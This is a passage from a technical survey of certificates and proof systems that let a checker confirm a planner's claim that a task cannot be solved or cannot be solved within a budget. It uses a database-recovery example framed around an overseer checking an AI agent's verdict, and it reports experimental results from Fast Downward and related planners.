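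The other two formats are lists of clauses, all of which must hold. A clause is a group of literals joined by "or". In a Horn formula, each clause has at most one literal without a negation sign. In a 2-CNF formula, each clause has at most two literals. The database certificate fits both descriptions, and so does the version with clean.

These limits make it easy to find contradictions. For a Horn formula, a program starts with all clauses that consist of a single variable, sets those variables to true and simplifies the remaining clauses, which may force further variables to be true. If a clause has no literals left, the formula is contradictory. Otherwise, setting all remaining variables to false satisfies the formula. In a 2-CNF formula, the clause "a or b" means that if a is false, b must be true, and if b is false, a must be true. A program follows these implications and reports a contradiction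 if some variable and its negation each imply the other.

To test whether a list of clauses implies another clause, the checker adds the negation of that clause to the list and looks for a contradiction. The table, based on a comparison by Eriksson, lists which operations can be done in polynomial time.

| Operation | BDD | Horn | 2-CNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test whether one set contains another | yes | yes | yes |
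| Intersect two sets | yes | yes | yes |
| Intersect any number of sets | no | yes | yes |
| Form the union of two sets | yes | no | no |
| Form the complement of a set | yes | no | no |

The entries for BDDs assume that all diagrams use the same variable order. A different order can make the diagram for the same set exponentially larger.

None of the formats is best for every set. A set defined by many pairs of variables that are never true together is easy to write as two-literal clauses, but it may have no compact BDD. The set of states in which an odd number of n variables are true has a BDD with 2n + 1 nodes, but the number of clauses needed to describe it grows exponentially with n. A solver can therefore find the right set and still fail to produce a usable certificate, because the set's description is too large in the format that the checker reads.

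### Testing one action

The third condition compares the situation before an action with the situation after it. To put both into one formula, the checker gives every variable v a second copy, v′ (read "v prime"). The plain variables describe the state before the action and the primed variables the state after it. For an action a, the checker writes a formula τₐ which requires that:

- v is true for every precondition v;
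- v′ is true for every variable v that the action adds;
- v′ is false for every variable v that the action deletes and does not add;
- v′ equals v for every other variable.

Let φ be the certificate and φ′ the same formula with primed variables. The action never leads out of the set exactly when φ ∧ τₐ implies φ′.

For make_key, which has no preconditions and adds key, the formula τₐ is

key′ ∧ (db ↔ db′) ∧ (backup ↔ backup′),

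where ↔ means "has the same value as". The checker has to show that this formula and ¬db ∧ ¬backup together imply ¬db′ ∧ ¬backup′. It begins with ¬db′ and assumes the opposite, that db′ is true. Then db must be true as well, which contradicts ¬db. The same argument works for backup′, so make_key passes.

For restore, τₐ includes the precondition backup, while the certificate includes ¬backup. These contradict each other whatever the values of the primed variables, so restore can never run inside the set. A contradiction implies everything, so restore passes the check too.

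With BDDs, each primed variable must be next to its original in the variable order, because the diagram for all the "same value" conditions could otherwise become very large. Eriksson later simplified the test so that the checker needs primed copies only of the variables that the action changes. Since make_key changes one variable, the checker needs one copy instead of 300 in a model with 300 variables.

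### Certificates in several pieces

Sometimes a solver can describe parts of an inductive set compactly but not the whole. Eriksson and colleagues therefore also allow certificates that consist of several sets, whose union or intersection is the inductive set. Building that union or intersection could produce a formula that is too large, so the checker must consider at most r sets at once, where r is fixed.

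For a union, the checker tests that:

- at least one piece contains s;
- no piece contains a goal state;
- for each piece and each action, some group of at most r pieces contains all the resulting states.

For an intersection, it tests that:

- every piece contains s;
- some group of at most r pieces has no goal state in common;
- for each piece P and each action, there is a group of at most r pieces such that the action leads from any state they share into P.

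The database certificate can be split into the pieces ¬db and ¬backup, with their intersection as the inductive set. Neither piece is inductive alone, because restore leads out of ¬db and make_backup leads out of ¬backup. But restore cannot run in ¬backup, so the checker can use that piece to show that restore never makes db true. Likewise, make_backup cannot run in ¬db, so it never makes backup true. The other three actions make neither variable true. Each test needs only one piece, so r = 1 is enough.

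The checker's work grows with r because it may have to try every group of up to r pieces. With 1,000 pieces, that means about 1,000 groups for r = 1, about 500,000 for r = 2 and about 167 million for r = 3. The checker repeats this search for every piece and every action. For any fixed r, the work is polynomial in the number of pieces. Without a limit on r, no polynomial-time method exists for unions of Horn or 2-CNF formulas unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

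Only BDDs need this method for intersections, since a checker can join any number of Horn or 2-CNF formulas into one list of clauses. The 2017 paper covered unions of Horn or 2-CNF formulas only for r = 1, and Eriksson later extended the result to every fixed r.

### How a solver finds the set

Many planning methods already compute something close to an inductive set when they determine that a task is unsolvable, so the solver only has to output it.

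The most direct method is exhaustive search. If a planner starts from s, explores every reachable state and finds no goal, the set of states it explored is a certificate. Some planners represent whole sets of states as BDDs while they search, so their final BDD serves as the certificate without extra computation.

A planner can also work backwards from the goal. In the database example, it starts with all states where db is true. It then adds those where backup and key are true, because restore leads from there to the goal, and then all other states where backup is true, because make_key can supply the key. No further states qualify, so recovery is possible exactly when db or backup is true. The complement is ¬db ∧ ¬backup, the certificate from above. Since it contains every unsolvable state, the overseer could reuse it for other states, which can reduce the computation needed for checking.

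#### Ignoring what actions destroy

Exhaustive search is too slow for large models. A much faster method, delete relaxation, assumes that actions never make a variable false. The planner starts with the variables that are true in s and repeatedly adds those that applicable actions can make true, until there are no more to add. If a goal variable is still missing, the task is unsolvable, because the real actions can achieve no more than the relaxed ones. This takes time proportional to the size of the task's description.

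The certificate is the formula in which every variable that never appeared is false. From {key}, the relaxed actions add nothing new, so db and backup never appear and the certificate is again ¬db ∧ ¬backup. The set of states that satisfy it is always inductive. Any action that adds a missing variable must also require one, or the planner would have applied it. That precondition is false in every state in the set, so the action cannot run.

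Delete relaxation fails to detect that a task is unsolvable when the cause is an action that destroys something. Suppose that creating a new key makes the old backup unreadable, so make_key now deletes backup. The agent is in state {backup}, without a key. It can have the backup or the key but never both, and restore needs both, so it cannot run restore. The relaxed planner keeps the backup after creating the key, so it can apply restore and does not detect that the task is unsolvable.

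A stronger method also tracks which pairs of variables can be true together. Here it finds that backup and key cannot, and the solver can return

¬db ∧ (¬backup ∨ ¬key).

The state {backup} satisfies this formula, and no goal state does. The action restore needs the forbidden pair, make_backup needs db, and make_key removes the backup as it adds the key, so the set is inductive. Planners can extend the method to groups of m variables, and the certificate then has a clause for each impossible group. The certificate may be too large for a single BDD, but Eriksson and colleagues found that a solver can store each clause as a separate BDD and present them as an intersection with r = 1.

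#### Using a simplified model

Abstraction methods group states together and search the resulting smaller model. Every real action has a counterpart in the smaller model, so if the goal is unreachable there, it is unreachable in the original task. The certificate is the set of all states in groups from which the goal is unreachable in the smaller model. This set is inductive because no action leads from one of these groups to a group from which the goal is reachable.

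In the original database model, a planner could ignore key and track only db and backup, which gives four groups of states. The restore action then needs only a backup. Even so, no action leads out of the group with neither a database nor a backup, which is the set ¬db ∧ ¬backup.

A more flexible method, merge-and-shrink, adds variables to the abstraction step by step and merges groups of states when the model becomes too large. If the planner adds one variable at a time, it can turn the result into a BDD with little computation. Ordinary versions of merge-and-shrink also discard states that the agent cannot reach from the start, even if the goal is reachable from them. This is harmless for finding plans, but the planner has to turn it off when producing a certificate, because a certificate that included such states could contain a goal state or a state from which an action leads outside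 the set.

#### Searching for traps

Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner (2016), in *Traps, Invariants, and Dead-Ends*, look for inductive sets directly. Their program, Trapper, takes all groups of up to k variables that cannot be true together with the goal. For each group and each applicable action, it records which other groups must hold afterwards. It discards a group if some action leads to none of the remaining groups, and repeats this until nothing changes. The states that contain at least one remaining group form a trap, another name for an inductive set. The running time grows exponentially with k, so in practice k is 1 or 2.

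In the paper's example, two counters, X and Y, start at 1, and the goal is for both to be at 3. Each action raises one counter by 1, but raising X to 3 resets Y to 1, and raising Y to 3 resets X to 1. Delete relaxation ignores the resets, so it wrongly treats the goal as reachable. Trapper finds the set of states in which at least one counter is at 1 or 2. Whenever one counter reaches 3, the other drops to 1, so the agent never leaves this set and can't reach the goal.

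This argument assumes that a counter never has two values at once. In STRIPS, "X is 1" and "X is 3" are separate variables, and the notation allows both to be true. The set that Trapper finds could therefore contain impossible states that formally satisfy the goal, and the checker would reject it. Eriksson and colleagues solve this by adding the background facts to the certificate, which becomes a union of Horn formulas with r = 1. The checker then tests those facts too. An AI agent that relies on facts such as "a file is never in two folders" would also have to include them in its certificate.

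#### Combining search with other methods

Most planners combine search with a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. If the heuristic detects that a state is unsolvable, the planner does not search beyond it. The states the planner has visited then no longer form an inductive set, because some actions lead to states that it skipped.

The solver can fix this with a union. Each visited state becomes a one-state piece, and the heuristic supplies an inductive set for each state that the planner skipped. Every action from a visited state leads either to another visited state or into one of the heuristic's sets, so r = 1 is enough. In a second Sokoban puzzle from Eriksson and colleagues, a box in the middle can move only into the row above or below, and it can never leave that row afterwards. A heuristic that detects this supplies one set for each row. The search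 then covers only the states in which the player walks around the unmoved box.

All the pieces must use the same format, so a solver cannot mix BDDs from one heuristic with Horn formulas from another. A later proof system for unsolvable tasks removed this restriction.

Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Search and Learn*, build traps during the search instead of computing them in advance. They also allow actions to lead out of a trap if those actions lead only to states that another method has already recognised as unsolvable. An error in that method could make the trap wrong, so to use the trap as a proof, the solver would also have to certify that those states are unsolvable.

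### The 2017 experiment

Eriksson and colleagues modified the Fast Downward planner to produce certificates and wrote a separate checker. They ran both on 702 unsolvable tasks from the first unsolvability competition and two other collections. For each task, the planner had 30 minutes and the checker had 4 hours, both with 2 GiB of memory. The planner searched with either hmax, a heuristic that uses delete relaxation, or the merge-and-shrink heuristic. All certificates used BDDs.

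| Heuristic | Found unsolvable by the original planner | Found unsolvable with a certificate | Certificate checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| hmax | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |

Every certificate the checker finished checking was valid. But an overseer who accepted only checked verdicts would have turned down 89 of the 212 correct verdicts reached with hmax, and 68 of the 223 reached with merge-and-shrink. The share of verdicts confirmed also varied by type of task. With each heuristic, the planner found ten sliding-tile puzzles unsolvable, and the checker confirmed all of them. In NoMystery, where trucks make deliveries with limited fuel, the planner used hmax to find 54 tasks unsolvable but produced certificates for only 20, of which the checker confirmed 16.

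The checker exceeded the time limit on all 13 unchecked hmax certificates and on 25 of the 36 unchecked merge-and-shrink certificates. It ran out of memory on the other 11. These two causes can overlap, because the BDD library seems to slow down when memory is short. Checking time grew slightly faster than linearly with certificate size, except for very small certificates, where the checker spent most of its time processing the task description.

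Eriksson repeated the experiment in 2019 on 697 tasks with 3.5 GiB of memory and the same time limits. With hmax, the planner found 225 tasks unsolvable and certified 175, and the checker confirmed 146. With merge-and-shrink, the numbers were 242, 207 and 187. The certificates ranged from a few kilobytes to more than 8.5 GiB and averaged about 530 MiB, much larger than the two literals in the database example.

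When producing certificates, the planner ran out of time on 38 of the 50 tasks lost with hmax and ran out of memory on 32 of the 35 lost with merge-and-shrink. Hmax is quick to compute, so the planner visits many states and must build a new BDD for each one that the heuristic recognises as unsolvable. Merge-and-shrink needs only one BDD for all such states, but the planner still has to store a BDD for each state it visits.

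The checker also depended on a file of hints from the planner, listing the piece that each action leads to from each visited state. Without hints, the checker may have to compare every piece with every other piece. For 10,000 pieces, that is up to 100 million comparisons per action instead of about 10,000. When Eriksson left the hints out, the checker confirmed only 66 of the 175 hmax certificates and 114 of the 207 from merge-and-shrink. The overseer does not have to trust the hints, because the checker still tests whether the named piece contains the resulting state. A wrong hint can waste time but cannot make the checker accept a false claim.

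## Proofs assembled from steps about dead states

A planner often uses several methods at once, but all pieces of an inductive certificate must share one format. For example, the merge-and-shrink heuristic uses a BDD to describe the states it identifies as unsolvable, while h², which tracks pairs of variables that can never be true together, uses Horn or 2-CNF formulas. A solver could therefore certify a search that uses either heuristic alone, but not one that uses both. Two merge-and-shrink heuristics cause the same problem if their BDDs test the variables in different orders.

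According to Eriksson, a deeper difficulty arises when a planner combines methods. Each method contributes only part of the reason why the task is unsolvable, and the planner never computes a single set that the agent cannot leave.

*A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2018) therefore lets the solver write a proof line by line. Each line states a fact about sets of states, and later lines can use that fact regardless of how the solver derived it. If the proof is invalid, the checker can also identify the line that failed, whereas an invalid inductive certificate gives little indication of where the mistake is.

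### Lines the checker tests and lines it matches

A state is dead if no plan from the starting state to the goal passes through it. This happens when the agent cannot reach the state from the starting state or cannot reach the goal from the state. A set of states is dead if every state in it is dead. Each line of a proof is a claim that one set is contained in another, that a set is dead, or that the task is unsolvable.

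The checker tests some lines of the proof, called basic statements, against the model. An example is the statement that every action available in one set leads into another set. A basic statement only compares sets (or lists of actions) and never states that a set is dead. It may combine only a limited number of sets or lists, so that the test stays fast.

Every other line follows from earlier lines by a derivation rule. The checker only confirms that those earlier lines are present and have exactly the form the rule requires, without using the model or the contents of the sets. This takes very little time, but if a rule needs the line "S₄ ∩ S₆ is dead" and the proof contains "S₆ ∩ S₄ is dead", the checker rejects the step, even though the two sets are the same. The solver has to add lines that derive one form from the other using rules from basic set theory.

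### The derivation rules

As before, I is the starting state, A is the set of actions, and Goal is the set of goal states. For a set of states S, S[A] is the set of states that a single action can produce from a state in S, and [A]S is the set of states from which a single action can lead into S. Sᶜ is the set of states outside S.

The simplest rules are that the empty set ∅ is dead, that the union of two dead sets is dead, and that any subset of a dead set is dead. Two more rules end a proof by concluding that the task is unsolvable, one if {I} is dead and the other if Goal is dead. They hold because every plan begins in the starting state and ends in a goal state.

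Four rules do most of the work. In each of them, D is a set that the proof has already shown to be dead.

| Rule | Lines the proof needs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, goal | S[A] ⊆ S ∪ D; S ∩ Goal is dead | S is dead |
| Forward, start | S[A] ⊆ S ∪ D; {I} ⊆ S | Sᶜ is dead |
| Backward, goal | [A]S ⊆ S ∪ D; Sᶜ ∩ Goal is dead | Sᶜ is dead |
| Backward, start | [A]S ⊆ S ∪ D; {I} ⊆ Sᶜ | S is dead |

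All four rules work because no plan can pass through D. Under the forward rules, an action from S leads to S or D, so a plan that enters S never leaves it. If the goal states in S are dead, no plan can end in S, so every state in S is dead. If the starting state is in S, every plan stays in S, so every state outside S is dead.

The backward rules require that any state from which an action leads into S is itself in S or D, so a plan that is in S at some point was in S at every earlier point. If the goal states outside S are dead, every plan ends in S and so stays in S throughout, which makes Sᶜ dead. If the starting state is outside S, no plan can ever enter S, so S is dead.

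Nicodemus, who later found a bug in the system's checker, proved in Lean that these rules never lead to a false conclusion and that every unsolvable task has a proof. The second result follows from the earlier work on inductive sets. An inductive certificate is the case D = ∅ of the first rule, and a tutorial by Eriksson and colleagues turns the set of all reachable states into an eight-line proof. Certificates made of many pieces are harder to convert. Eriksson's method takes time that grows with the square of the number of pieces.

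### A proof in two steps

In the database example, suppose we remove make_key from the model, so the agent cannot create a key. The agent is in the state {backup}, with a backup but neither a database nor a key, and the goal is still {db}. The agent cannot run restore without a key or make_backup without a database. It can run drop_db, which changes nothing, and drop_backup, which leads to the empty state.

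Let N be the set of states that satisfy ¬db ∧ ¬backup. The solver first proves that N is dead, then uses this to show that the starting state is dead.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ is dead | Rule for the empty set |
| 2 | N[A] ⊆ N ∪ ∅ | Tested against the model |
| 3 | N ∩ Goal ⊆ ∅ | Tested against the model |
| 4 | N ∩ Goal is dead | Subset of a dead set (1, 3) |
| 5 | N is dead | Forward, goal (2, 1, 4) |
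| 6 | {I}[A] ⊆ {I} ∪ N | Tested against the model |
| 7 | {I} ∩ Goal ⊆ ∅ | Tested against the model |
| 8 | {I} ∩ Goal is dead | Subset of a dead set (1, 7) |
| 9 | {I} is dead | Forward, goal (6, 5, 8) |
| 10 | The task is unsolvable | The starting state is dead (9) |

The checker uses the model for only four of the ten lines. Line 2 includes "∪ ∅" because the rule used in line 5 requires a union on the right-hand side. If the solver had written N[A] ⊆ N, the checker would have rejected line 5.

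For a task this small, the solver could also have returned the single inductive set ¬db ∧ ¬key. A proof in steps is more useful when different methods supply its two parts. Lines 1 to 5 could come from a heuristic that recognises N as unsolvable, and lines 6 to 9 from a search that stopped when it reached N.

### Joining sets in different formats

Suppose the heuristic wrote N as a Horn formula, while the search keeps an explicit list of states. Line 6 would then mix two formats, which the checker does not allow in statements about actions. The solver instead creates an explicit list E = {∅}, containing the empty state, the only state in N that the search reached. It adds the basic statement E ⊆ N, since only basic statements may have different formats on their two sides. Since N is dead, so is E, and the solver can replace line 6 with {I}[A] ⊆ {I} ∪ E, which uses only explicit lists.

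A search with several heuristics follows the same pattern. When a heuristic recognises a state as unsolvable, the solver writes a short proof in that heuristic's own format and a line that transfers the result to the format of the search. At the end, the solver proves that every action from a visited state leads to another visited state or to a dead one. Eriksson's example, with two unsolvable states from two heuristics, takes 25 lines. Each further unsolvable state would add nine lines, so a search with 10,000 such states would need about 90,000 lines, most of them trivial to check.

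The checker cannot handle some combinations of formats. An explicit list can be combined with any other format, and the checker can quickly test whether a set given as a BDD lies inside a set given as a Horn formula. There is no known fast test for whether a set given as a Horn formula lies inside a set given as a BDD. A solver must make that comparison another way, for example through an explicit list, which is practical only if the list is short.

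### Unreachable states count as dead

The definition of a dead state includes states that the agent cannot reach, because planners rule out states by working forward from the start as well as backward from the goal. In the task without make_key, the agent starts without a key and no action creates one, so no action leads out of the set of states without a key. By the forward rule for the start, all states with a key are therefore dead.

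The solver can now work backwards from the goal. An action can lead to a state with a database only if the database already exists or restore brings it back. But restore needs a key, and all states with a key are dead. By the backward rule for the goal, every state without a database is therefore dead, including the starting state. Neither half of this argument is enough on its own. Eriksson and colleagues use the same pattern to certify a method by Alcázar and Torralba (2015), which alternates forward and backward passes to find pairs of facts that never occur together on a plan. Each pass uses the pairs found by the previous pass.

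This definition can mislead an overseer. The proof shows that {backup, key} is dead, although a single restore from that state would bring the database back. It is dead only because an agent that starts without a key can never get there. Suppose that the agent has since found a copy of the key in an old email, but the task description still gives {backup} as the starting state. The proof is valid, and it even shows that the agent's actual state is dead, yet the agent could recover the database in one action.

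The overseer, not the solver, should therefore enter the agent's current state as the starting state, and the overseer should accept only a proof that ends with "the task is unsolvable". The agent is already in the starting state, so that state is dead only if no plan leads from it to the goal. A proof that some other state is dead may not show whether the agent could recover from that state.

The formal definition of a dead state in Eriksson's thesis counted only the states that a plan reaches after its first action, its second action and so on, so a starting state could be dead even though a plan existed. Nicodemus noticed that this did not match the definition in words and corrected it for the Lean version.

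Lines 1 to 5 of the two-step proof do not refer to the starting state, so they are equally valid for any other starting state. Every state in N is therefore unsolvable, not just unreachable. An overseer could store these lines and reuse them when the agent's state changes, if the actions and the goal stay the same. Results that rely on one of the two rules about the starting state would need a new proof.

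### The 2018 experiment

Eriksson and colleagues wrote a checker for the new proofs and added proof output to Fast Downward, which they had also used in 2017, and to a clause-learning planner by Steinmetz and Hoffmann. The second planner improves its heuristic during the search by tracking more and more groups of variables that cannot all become true together. In the version tested, it continues until the heuristic shows that the starting state is unsolvable. The proof then needs only one Horn formula, with a clause for each impossible group.

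The planners ran on 697 unsolvable tasks, with the same time and memory limits as in 2017. The last column gives the results for inductive certificates, where those were tested.

| Method | Found unsolvable by the original planner | Found unsolvable with a proof | Proof checked | Inductive certificate checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hmax | 211 | 168 | 167 | 125 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 230 | 191 | 184 | 163 |
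| h² | 183 | 177 | 177 | – |
| Merge-and-shrink with h² | 204 | 199 | 195 | – |
| Clause learning | 385 | 386 | 383 | – |

With clause learning, the planner solved one more task when it also had to write a proof, probably because of small differences in running time near the limit. Merge-and-shrink combined with h² is the case that inductive certificates could not handle, and the checker confirmed 195 of the 204 verdicts from this combination.

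The checker was no longer the main obstacle. It confirmed all but one of the hmax proofs, and most of the verdicts left unconfirmed were for tasks on which the planner ran out of time or memory while producing the proof. An overseer who accepted only checked verdicts would still have rejected 44 of the 211 correct verdicts from hmax and 46 of the 230 from merge-and-shrink, but almost none from clause learning, so the number of correct verdicts lost by requiring proofs depends heavily on the solver's method.

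With merge-and-shrink, the planner produced 200 inductive certificates but only 191 proofs in the new format, because the proofs often needed more memory to produce. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the extra memory goes to the BDD of all visited states, which the planner has to build for the new format. The checker finished checking far more of the proofs than of the certificates, partly because it can discard a formula as soon as no later line uses it. Merge-and-shrink proofs were often much smaller than the inductive certificates for the same tasks. In one case, the proof took up 60 KiB and the certificate 19.2 GiB. For hmax, the sizes hardly changed, but on harder tasks the planner needed only about a tenth of the time.

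Of the 386 proofs from clause learning, 292 came from two types of task, NoMystery (deliveries with limited fuel) and Rovers (vehicles collecting samples). Clause learning solved none of the sliding-tile puzzles, while hmax and merge-and-shrink each solved ten, and the checker confirmed all of those results. So an overseer is better off with a checker that accepts proofs from many methods than with a single solver.

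### A planner that differed from its paper

At first, the checker rejected proofs from the clause-learning planner in two types of task. Eriksson and colleagues had written the proof output according to the heuristic defined in Steinmetz and Hoffmann's paper. When they looked into the rejections, they found that the program used a stronger version of the heuristic, which also took into account pairs of facts that can never be true together. The proofs left these pairs out, so some of their steps did not follow.

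Eriksson and colleagues fixed the problem by adding the pairs to the groups of variables in the proof. The results in the table come from the repaired proofs. The planner's verdicts were apparently correct all along, since the checker later confirmed nearly all of them. The rejections revealed a difference between the program and its published description that readers of the paper could not have noticed. A rejected proof therefore gives an overseer reason to investigate the solver, even if the verdict later turns out to be true.

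### Proofs from property directed reachability

The 2018 system did not cover planners that rely on SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable. Eriksson and Helmert (2020), in *Certified Unsolvability for SAT Planning with Property Directed Reachability*, extended the system to one family of these planners, those that use property directed reachability (PDR). PDR comes from model checking, and Suda adapted it to planning in 2014.

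PDR keeps a series of sets of states called layers. Layer 0 contains the goal states. Layer i contains every state from which the agent can reach the goal in at most i steps, and possibly others. Every layer except layer 0 starts as the set of all states, and the planner shrinks it over time. In round n, the planner looks for a path that starts in layer n and moves down one layer with each action. If it gets stuck in a state, it looks for a reason, which is a small group of literals that is enough to rule out the next step. It then removes all states with those literals from that layer and the ones below. If two neighbouring layers are equal at the end of a round, the task is unsolvable, because going back one more step from the goal adds no new states.

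The task without make_key takes two rounds. Layer 0 is db. In round 1, the planner looks for a single action that leads from {backup} to a state with db and finds none. The reason is ¬db ∧ ¬key, since with neither a database nor a key, no single action can produce a database. Layer 1 is therefore db ∨ key. In round 2, the planner looks for an action that leads from {backup} into layer 1, but none produces a database or a key. The reason is the same, so layer 2 is also db ∨ key. The planner stops because layers 1 and 2 are equal and do not contain the starting state.

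The proof follows from the final layer. No action leads into db ∨ key from outside it, and the starting state is outside it. The set is therefore dead by the backward rule for the start. It contains all goal states, so they are dead too, and the task is unsolvable.

For ordinary STRIPS tasks, this needs no new rules. An additional true variable never prevents an action or spoils a goal, so the smallest reason for failure always consists of false variables. The layers are then lists of clauses without negations. Such lists are a special case of dual-Horn formulas, in which each clause has at most one negated variable. Eriksson and Helmert only had to add the dual-Horn format, which the checker can handle as quickly as Horn formulas.

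This changes if an action can require a variable to be false. An agent's tools often have such conditions. For example, a command may create a file only if no file with that name exists. The layers can then contain clauses of any kind, and no fast general method is known for testing whether one list of such clauses implies another. Eriksson and Helmert solve this by attaching further certificates to the basic statements. PDR has already run a SAT solver on each of the hard checks during its search, and most SAT solvers can produce a certificate when they find a formula unsatisfiable. The proof includes these certificates, and an existing SAT proof checker verifies them. The overseer then has to trust that second checker too. Alternatively, the overseer can avoid negative conditions by adding a variable such as "no file with this name exists" and updating it in every action that creates or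 deletes the file.

Eriksson and Helmert tested only the version of PDR that doesn't use a SAT solver, on 704 STRIPS tasks. The planner again had 30 minutes, but the checker had only 2 hours. The original planner found 388 tasks unsolvable, the version with proof output certified 384, and the checker confirmed 382 and ran out of time on the other two. The proofs averaged less than 0.5 MiB. Clause learning did about equally well, with 394 tasks found unsolvable, 386 certified and 385 confirmed. For hmax, the figures were 203, 156 and 140. PDR and clause learning both end with a short reason that covers the whole task, so their proofs need not record the search state by state.

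Several common planning techniques still had no proofs in this system. Some planners skip a sequence of actions because it mirrors another one, because the order of two actions makes no difference, or because another state is at least as good. Eriksson and Helmert call all of these "what-if" reasoning. The planner shows only that if the skipped sequence worked, another sequence it does consider would work too. The rules about dead states cannot express this, because a skipped state may well be part of a working plan. An overseer who requires proofs in this format has to run the planner with those techniques switched off, and some tasks may then take too long to solve.

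## Proofs about budgets, deadlines and quantities

The proofs so far rule out every plan, however long or expensive. Often an overseer only needs to know that no plan stays within a limit. The agent may have $400 left to spend, or the hosting company may erase its last copy of the data at midnight. A recovery plan that exceeds the limit is useless, so the certificate has to track quantities as well as states.

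### No plan within the budget

Suppose every action has a whole-number cost of 0 or more, and a plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, by Simon Dold and colleagues, introduces lower-bound certificates, which prove that no plan costs less than a bound B. Their main purpose is to show that a plan is the cheapest possible, but they can also show that a budget is too small. If the agent can spend at most 4, the overseer asks for a certificate with B = 5.

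The certificate describes a set of pairs (s, c), where s is a state and c is the total cost so far. It has to meet three conditions:

1. The set contains the starting state with cost 0.
2. Every goal state in the set has a cost of at least B.
3. If the set contains (s, c), and an action available in s keeps the total cost below B, the set also contains the resulting state with the new total.

As with an inductive set, a plan that cost less than B would stay inside the set. It would then end in a goal state in the set, which condition 2 forbids, so no such plan exists. Conversely, if no such plan exists, the set of all pairs the agent can reach meets the conditions.

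Take the agent in state {backup}, which has a backup but no key, and count costs in hundreds of dollars. The action make_key costs 2, restore costs 3 and the other actions are free. The solver returns the set of all pairs in which

- c ≥ 2 if key is true, and
- c ≥ 5 if db is true.

The starting pair is in the set because neither variable is true, and every goal state in the set costs at least 5. The action make_key adds 2 to the cost, so the total is at least 2 once the key exists. Since restore needs the key, the total is at least 2 before restore and at least 5 after restore. The other three actions make neither variable true and never lower the cost. The agent therefore cannot recover the database for $400. It could recover the database for $500 by creating the key and restoring the backup, so no certificate exists for B = 6.

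Costs can also express a safety rule. If the overseer gives each unsafe action a cost of B, no plan that costs less than B can include an unsafe action. The action restore_server, which overwrites other customers' data, would cost 5 here, and the certificate above would remain valid.

A large enough bound proves that a task has no plan. If a task with n variables has a plan, then it has a cheapest plan that visits no state twice and so has at most 2ⁿ − 1 actions. If the most expensive action costs m, a certificate for B = (2ⁿ − 1)m + 1 therefore rules out every plan. In the database example, B is 7 × 3 + 1 = 22.

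### Writing the argument as inequalities

The certificate uses pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over variables that are either 0 or 1. With ¬x as shorthand for 1 − x, the clause "db or key" becomes db + key ≥ 1. These constraints can also express arithmetic. If the variables c₂, c₁ and c₀ are the binary digits of the total cost, then C = 4c₂ + 2c₁ + c₀, and the two conditions in the example become

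C + 2·¬key ≥ 2 and C + 5·¬db ≥ 5.

When key is true, ¬key is 0 and the first constraint requires C ≥ 2. When key is false, the constraint always holds.

A proof derives new constraints from old ones using the rules of a system called cutting planes:

- Every literal is at least 0.
- The solver may multiply constraints by whole numbers that are 0 or higher and add them together.
- It may divide a constraint by a positive whole number and round all the numbers up, so 2x + 2y ≥ 3 becomes x + y ≥ 2.
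- It may lower any coefficient that exceeds the right-hand side to that value, so 5x + y ≥ 2 becomes 2x + y ≥ 2.

The last two rules are valid because the variables only take whole numbers as values. As before, primed variables describe the situation after an action. The solver can prove that restore leads to a cost of at least 5 as follows.

| Line | Constraint | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C + 2·¬key ≥ 2 | The pair before the action is in the set |
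| 2 | key ≥ 1 | restore needs the key |
| 3 | C ≥ 2 | Line 1 plus twice line 2, since key + ¬key = 1 |
| 4 | C′ − C ≥ 3 | restore costs 3 |
| 5 | C′ ≥ 5 | Line 3 plus line 4 |
| 6 | C′ + 5·¬db′ ≥ 5 | Line 5 plus five times ¬db′ ≥ 0 |

Line 6 is the condition on db for the new pair, and the condition on key also follows from line 5. In practice most steps are shorter, because the solver may add a constraint without writing out its derivation. The checker then assumes the constraint is false and looks for a contradiction by filling in forced values, much as it does with Horn formulas.

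For larger sets, the solver uses reification, which introduces a new variable r that is 1 exactly when some constraint holds. For "the total cost is at least 5", it adds

C + 5·¬r ≥ 5 and 4·¬c₂ + 2·¬c₁ + ¬c₀ + 3r ≥ 3.

If r is 1, the first constraint requires C ≥ 5. The left-hand side of the second is 7 − C + 3r, so if r is 0, C is at most 4. Later definitions can use r like any other variable, which lets the solver build a complicated set from simple parts, as an engineer builds a circuit from gates.

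The solver can describe the set with any such circuit, not just a BDD or Horn formula, because it must also prove each of the three conditions. Helmert and Schindler (2026) point out in *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking* that the checker then needs only polynomial time. Without the proofs, checking the conditions is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

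The checker itself turns the planning task into constraints, so the solver cannot introduce errors into the actions' effects or costs. It passes the three proofs to VeriPB, an existing proof checker with a formally verified backend (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026, *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB*).

### How a planner finds the set

Dold and colleagues show how to obtain these certificates from A*, the most common search method for finding lowest-cost plans. For each state it has found, A* adds the cost so far, g, to a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost, h, which must never exceed the true value. It always continues from the state with the lowest sum. Once every state left to explore has g + h ≥ B, no plan can cost less than B.

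The certificate then contains each state the search has continued from, paired with every cost of at least g. For the states still waiting, the heuristic supplies its own set of pairs and proofs. When proving that a plan has the lowest cost, B is unknown until the planner finds the plan, so the planner writes placeholders in the proof and fills them in at the end. An overseer with a fixed budget knows B from the start.

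In the database example, suppose the heuristic is a pattern database, a table of the lowest costs in a smaller model, which here ignores key. Its estimate from {backup} is 3, because restore no longer needs a key. That is below 5, so the search has to continue from {backup}. Creating the key leads to a state with g = 2 and h = 3. Dropping the backup leads to a state with no plan even in the smaller model, and drop_db changes nothing. No waiting state can lead to a plan with a cost below 5, so the search can stop after continuing from a single state.

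The heuristic hmax doesn't need the search here. It uses delete relaxation to estimate the cost of making each variable true, and counts only the precondition with the highest cost for each action. It gives 2 for key and 2 + 3 = 5 for db, the same numbers as in the certificate above. But hmax needs a new set for every state it evaluates, whereas a pattern database uses the same set for all of them, so the planner has to write most of the pattern database's proof only once.

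Earlier optimality certificates were less practical. One version made the planning task exponentially larger, and another was poorly suited to pattern databases.

### What has been built and measured

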